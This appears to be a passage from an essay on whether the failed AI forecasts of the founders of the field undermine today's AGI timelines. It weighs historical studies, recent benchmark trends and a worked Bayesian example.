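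| Forecast | First source | Deadline | Outcome | Date | Possibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is world chess champion | Simon and Newell's talk, November 1957 | November 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997 | Wrong by about 30 years | Right |
| Computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | Same talk | November 1967 | Software solved the Robbins problem in 1996 (proof only) | Wrong by at least 29 years | Right about the proof |
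| Critics accept a computer's music | Same talk | November 1967 | No agreed test | Unclear | Not refuted |
| Most psychological theories take the form of programs or statements about them | Same talk | November 1967 | Psychologists widely accepted the mind as a computer after the late 1970s | Wrong | Partly right |
| Machines can do any work a man can do | Simon's book of 1960, not 1965 | 1980 | Not by 1997, on Simon's own account | Wrong by at least 17 years | Open |
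| Machines may surpass us in general intelligence | Minsky, 1961 | "Our lifetime" | Not before Minsky's death in 2016 | Wrong, apart from the "may" | Open |
| Artificial intelligence substantially solved | Minsky's textbook, 1967 | About 1997 | Not by about 1997, on Minsky's own account | Wrong | Open |
| Machine with average human intelligence | Life magazine, 1970; Minsky denied it | 1973 to 1978 | No such machine | Wrong, if he said it | Open |
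| AI takes five to 500 years | McCarthy, 1977 | 1982 to 2477 | Still running | Not yet testable | Open |

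## Do the failed predictions count against today's AGI timelines?

The early failures alone don't show that today's AGI timelines are wrong, but a critic can make a stronger argument from the reasons for those failures. The founders of AI were probably better placed than anyone to judge how hard their problem was, because they had working programs and could watch them improve. They still expected general machine intelligence decades too early, because success on small problems was poor evidence about larger ones. The people who publish AGI timelines today also tend to be close to the field, to argue from recent successes, and to have money or reputations at stake. They can't learn from their mistakes as weather forecasters do, because by most accounts AGI has not happened yet. On this argument, their dates deserve little weight until they show that their method is better than Simon's.

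The famous failed predictions count against today's timelines only if they were typical of what researchers expected, and if today's forecasters are repeating whatever caused them. The record is also less informative than it looks, because until AGI exists, every forecast of it will have either failed or not yet come due, whether AGI is one year away or five hundred.

### Were the famous failures typical?

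Muehlhauser (2016), who wrote the Coefficient Giving study of past forecasts, read or skimmed several histories of AI and traced many predictions to their original sources. He found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. But the vast majority of early AI publications did not forecast when human-level machines would arrive, and he thinks researchers with doubts may have had less reason to publish them. The 1972 poll of computer scientists, the only expert survey he found from the period, also suggests that the optimists were a minority. By 1972, though, the field had already had several disappointments, so the poll can't show what researchers thought when Simon gave his talk.

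The optimists did not persuade everyone at the time either. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, admitted that he was no expert on computers and then described the limits of current programs. McCarthy told him that his general picture was "almost completely false" because it was static. When Minsky bet that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

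Muehlhauser doubts that the AI boom of the early 1980s promised human-level machines. He thinks it was mostly about expert systems, programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. Only three of the individual predictions of human-level AI he examined date from between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn that expectations were too high. If he is right, there was one clear period in which leading experts expected general intelligence much too soon, rather than the long series that critics often describe.

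*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) has the best evidence for a longer series. It uses a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. Of 62 experts, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-experts (39 per cent). The 15 forecasts that had already failed followed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts were any better than other people at predicting AI. They rejected the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save themselves from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

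A single forecaster can also push a predicted date back. In 1962 I. J. Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, sixteen years ahead. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine in about 1994, twenty-four years ahead.

These results are a reason to doubt experts' dates, but they have little to do with the founders. Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from a version of the same collection and found that only five came from the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser counts 29 others, but the groups then add up to 75, so the right figure is probably 19.) If Kruel's interviewees followed the usual pattern of predicting AI 16 to 25 years ahead, those interviewed in 2012 expected it between 2028 and 2037. In that case, a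 good part of the evidence that AI is "always twenty years away" consists of forecasts that may yet come true.

### What expert confidence was worth

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) tried to judge the Dartmouth proposal by what people knew in 1955. They called it wildly inaccurate but thought it would have seemed the most reliable estimate of its day. Its organisers included the designer of IBM's first mass-produced computer and the founder of information theory, and they had divided the problem into sensible parts. Computers were already doing calculations that had required highly skilled people, so nobody had much reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be far harder.

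Armstrong and his co-authors concede that a critic in 1955 had grounds for doubt. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is. The IBM 701 had only 73,728 bits of memory, so anyone who expected such a machine to think had to assume that most of the brain's activity was wasted.

"Wildly inaccurate" seems a harsh description of the proposal, which made only a modest promise. It is a fairer description of the proposal's underlying assumption that language and abstraction were problems of a manageable size.

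Armstrong and colleagues explain the error partly through psychological research on expert judgement. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar tasks repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. AGI forecasters have neither advantage. Forecasting is also harder if the remaining work needs a new idea as well as effort and money. Managers can often estimate how long a large but familiar job will take, but they can't predict when someone will have the idea a project needs. A forecaster who assumes that AGI needs only more effort therefore has to argue for this, and many do not.

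If the most credible estimate of 1955 was this poor, strong credentials and a well-organised plan are not enough to make a predicted date credible in 2026. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, was the better guide in the 1960s. Muehlhauser expected Dreyfus's 1965 paper to be weak, but after reading it he judged its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He thinks he would probably have sided with doubters such as Shannon and Pierce if he had studied the question for more than 40 hours, especially after 1965. He might well have believed the hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on it, mostly talking to optimists. He admits that hindsight makes such guesses unreliable.

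Dreyfus's example is also a warning to sceptics. He often wrote that a digital computer could not do something when he meant that a computer programmed with the methods of the time could not do it. He was largely right about the methods, but a reader who took him literally would have been wrong about computers. Lack of feedback is just as much a problem for someone who says that AGI is fifty years away. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be far less certain of any date, which means taking both earlier and later dates more seriously.

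### Measured trends

Simon extrapolated from programs that were not measured on a common scale, so he could not measure how fast machines were improving or how far they still had to go.

Today's forecasters have several such scales. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, records how long human experts take to do software tasks, then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes using this measure for a forecast that January. The best model then had a time horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would have given 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed 24 in case progress had sped up. Within two months a newer model had reached about 12 hours, and she thought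 her forecast was much too conservative. The new figure was rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks in METR's test.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked a wider range of forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Company leaders were the main exception, as what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen.

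| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (his own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (his own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
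| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and several of the forecasts he scored were his own. But he reports errors in both directions. Two of his five formal forecasts were much too low and three fell within his ranges, although his estimate for AI revenue may prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

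His results are good evidence against the idea that people who study AI always expect too much of it, but they do not test anyone's date for AGI. The company leaders, whose position is most like that of the founders, still made the same kind of mistake. They were off by a factor of up to three, not much better than the factor of four that Simon conceded over chess. If the same factor applied to a forecast of AGI in five years, AGI would arrive in five to fifteen years, but nobody knows whether errors on six-month forecasts carry over to longer ones.

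Forecasters who predict benchmark scores at least get the feedback that Simon lacked. Todd identified two mistakes in his early forecasts. He had not been sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he had not appreciated that a rise from 2 to 4 per cent on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20 per cent. He corrected both by the end of 2025, and his forecasts improved.

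This practice makes people better at forecasting benchmarks, but they still have to judge what score or time horizon would amount to AGI. The three forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 also relied on a measured trend, the growth of computing power, and the forecasters had to guess how much power would match a brain. Press wrote his columns before any of these recent results appeared, so he doesn't address them.

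### Benchmarks and open-ended work

The historian Thomas Haigh doubts that good test results lead to general intelligence. His *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, compares Simon's 1960 forecast with those of today's technology leaders, whom he considers even more confident. Haigh gives Simon's deadline as a decade, but Simon wrote twenty years. As of 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI within four or five years and Elon Musk within one or two. Haigh sees disappointment as the main theme of AI's history before the 2010s. Methods that impressed people on toy problems failed on practical ones.

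Haigh suspects that chatbots pass exams because their training text contains many similar questions. He tested ChatGPT on the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show in which a contestant improves the odds of winning a car by switching doors. He made six small changes, each of which removed the advantage of switching, and ChatGPT recommended switching every time. In one case it advised the contestant to choose an open door with a goat behind it.

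That was a fair criticism of the chatbots of 2024, but later results count against his explanation. Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics. It could not have copied the solutions from its training text, since nobody had found them. Haigh's more general point, that passing tests is not the same as having general ability, does not depend on his explanation.

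Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make that point while accepting that AI is improving quickly. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Most of the questions in Todd's scoring have checkable answers, so his findings and theirs can both be right. Revenue is harder to reconcile with their view, because customers are paying far more than superforecasters expected, though perhaps largely for work that is easy to check, such as programming.

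Kapoor and colleagues also argue that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials still take years. This is a good reason to expect AI's effects on society to lag behind its abilities, but a weaker reason to expect AGI itself to be late, because the usual definitions of AGI concern what a machine can do, not how widely people use it.

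In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected time horizons with the length of tasks that AI completes in practice inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 per cent success, horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. For AI 2027, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, the ratios were 111 and 114. Yet Todd counts the same scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because events overall have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. Naam and Todd seem to disagree mostly about whether to measure task length or the overall pace of events.

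A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. If horizons in real work doubled as often as in Cotra's long-run trend, they would reach any given length a little over two and a half years after the benchmark horizons did. A fixed gap would therefore delay AGI rather than rule it out. Naam's stronger objection is that the gap is growing. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly than the projections. If that continues, the delay could be far longer, though four months is a short period to extrapolate from.

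### Which history to use

Some of the disagreement is about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They argue that the two camps differ on three questions that science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how long a period of history forecasters should use, and whether technology will advance exponentially, steadily or hardly at all.

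Forecasts on both sides of the last question have failed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The sceptic Theodore Modis holds that growth under competition follows an S-shaped curve and eventually levels off. In 2005 he fitted such a curve to internet use and expected use to settle at about 72 per cent of the population. In the United States, internet use is now around 92 per cent and still rising, although Modis had said that his figure was only notional.

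Fisher and Severini think that anyone who says AGI is on the horizon carries a heavy burden of proof, since they must show that intelligence need not be biological, that history follows a stable pattern and that exponential progress will continue. This is a reasonable demand of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who traces accelerating progress back to the Big Bang, but it asks too much of someone who forecasts AGI by 2030. That forecast requires present trends to measure the right thing and last four more years, and it doesn't depend on a pattern across all of history.

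But the track-record argument depends partly on which forecasts are counted. No dated forecast of AGI has clearly come true, while most of the recent forecasts that Todd scored were too cautious. A critic who cites Simon's and Minsky's failed predictions should explain why the recent forecasts count for less.

It also helps to separate a forecast's direction from its speed, as Williams (2026) does in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. He describes a widespread view that AI will soon automate AI research, then far surpass people, then transform the world shortly afterwards. Each of these claims combines a direction with a speed. The founders' failures are mainly evidence about speed, which is also the part of a forecast Press trusts least.

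### How much should a bad record count?

A small calculation shows how far past failures should lower confidence in a new forecast. All the numbers in it are illustrative.

Suppose a group of experts forecasts AGI within twenty years. Forecasts like theirs come true half the time if the experts have insight, and 5 per cent of the time, by luck, if they have none. Before looking at their record, we think the two possibilities are equally likely, so the chance that the forecast is right is halfway between 50 and 5 per cent, or 27.5 per cent.

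Now suppose one earlier forecast by similar experts failed. Failure was more likely if they had no insight (95 per cent) than if they had some (50 per cent), so by Bayes' theorem the probability that they have insight falls from 50 per cent to 0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.95), or about 34 per cent. The chance that the new forecast is right falls to about 21 per cent. Five independent failures would reduce that chance to about 7 per cent.

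Finally, suppose the experts can point to a measured trend that would be four times as likely to appear if AGI were coming within twenty years as if it were not. That multiplies the odds by four.

| Earlier failures | Chance the forecast is right, from the record alone | Chance after adding the trend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 60% |
| One | 21% | 51% |
| Five, independent | 7% | 22% |

The middle column never drops below 5 per cent, however many failures we add, because experts without insight can still be right by luck. Their failures are a reason to ignore them but don't suggest that AGI is impossible.

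The last row also exaggerates the case against the founders, because their failures were not independent and amount to something closer to one failure than to five. The founders shared ideas and worked from the same few programs. Simon's forecast was also bound to fail if Minsky's did, because any machine that could do all human work by Simon's deadline of 1980 would have met Minsky's deadline of 1997.

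The factor of four matters more than the difference between no failures and one. Readers impressed by Todd's results might make it larger. Those who agree with Kapoor and colleagues that progress on checkable tasks reveals little about open-ended tasks might set it close to one, which would leave the forecast at about 21 per cent. On these numbers, examining what the benchmarks measure is more useful for judging an AGI timeline than examining what Simon said in 1957.
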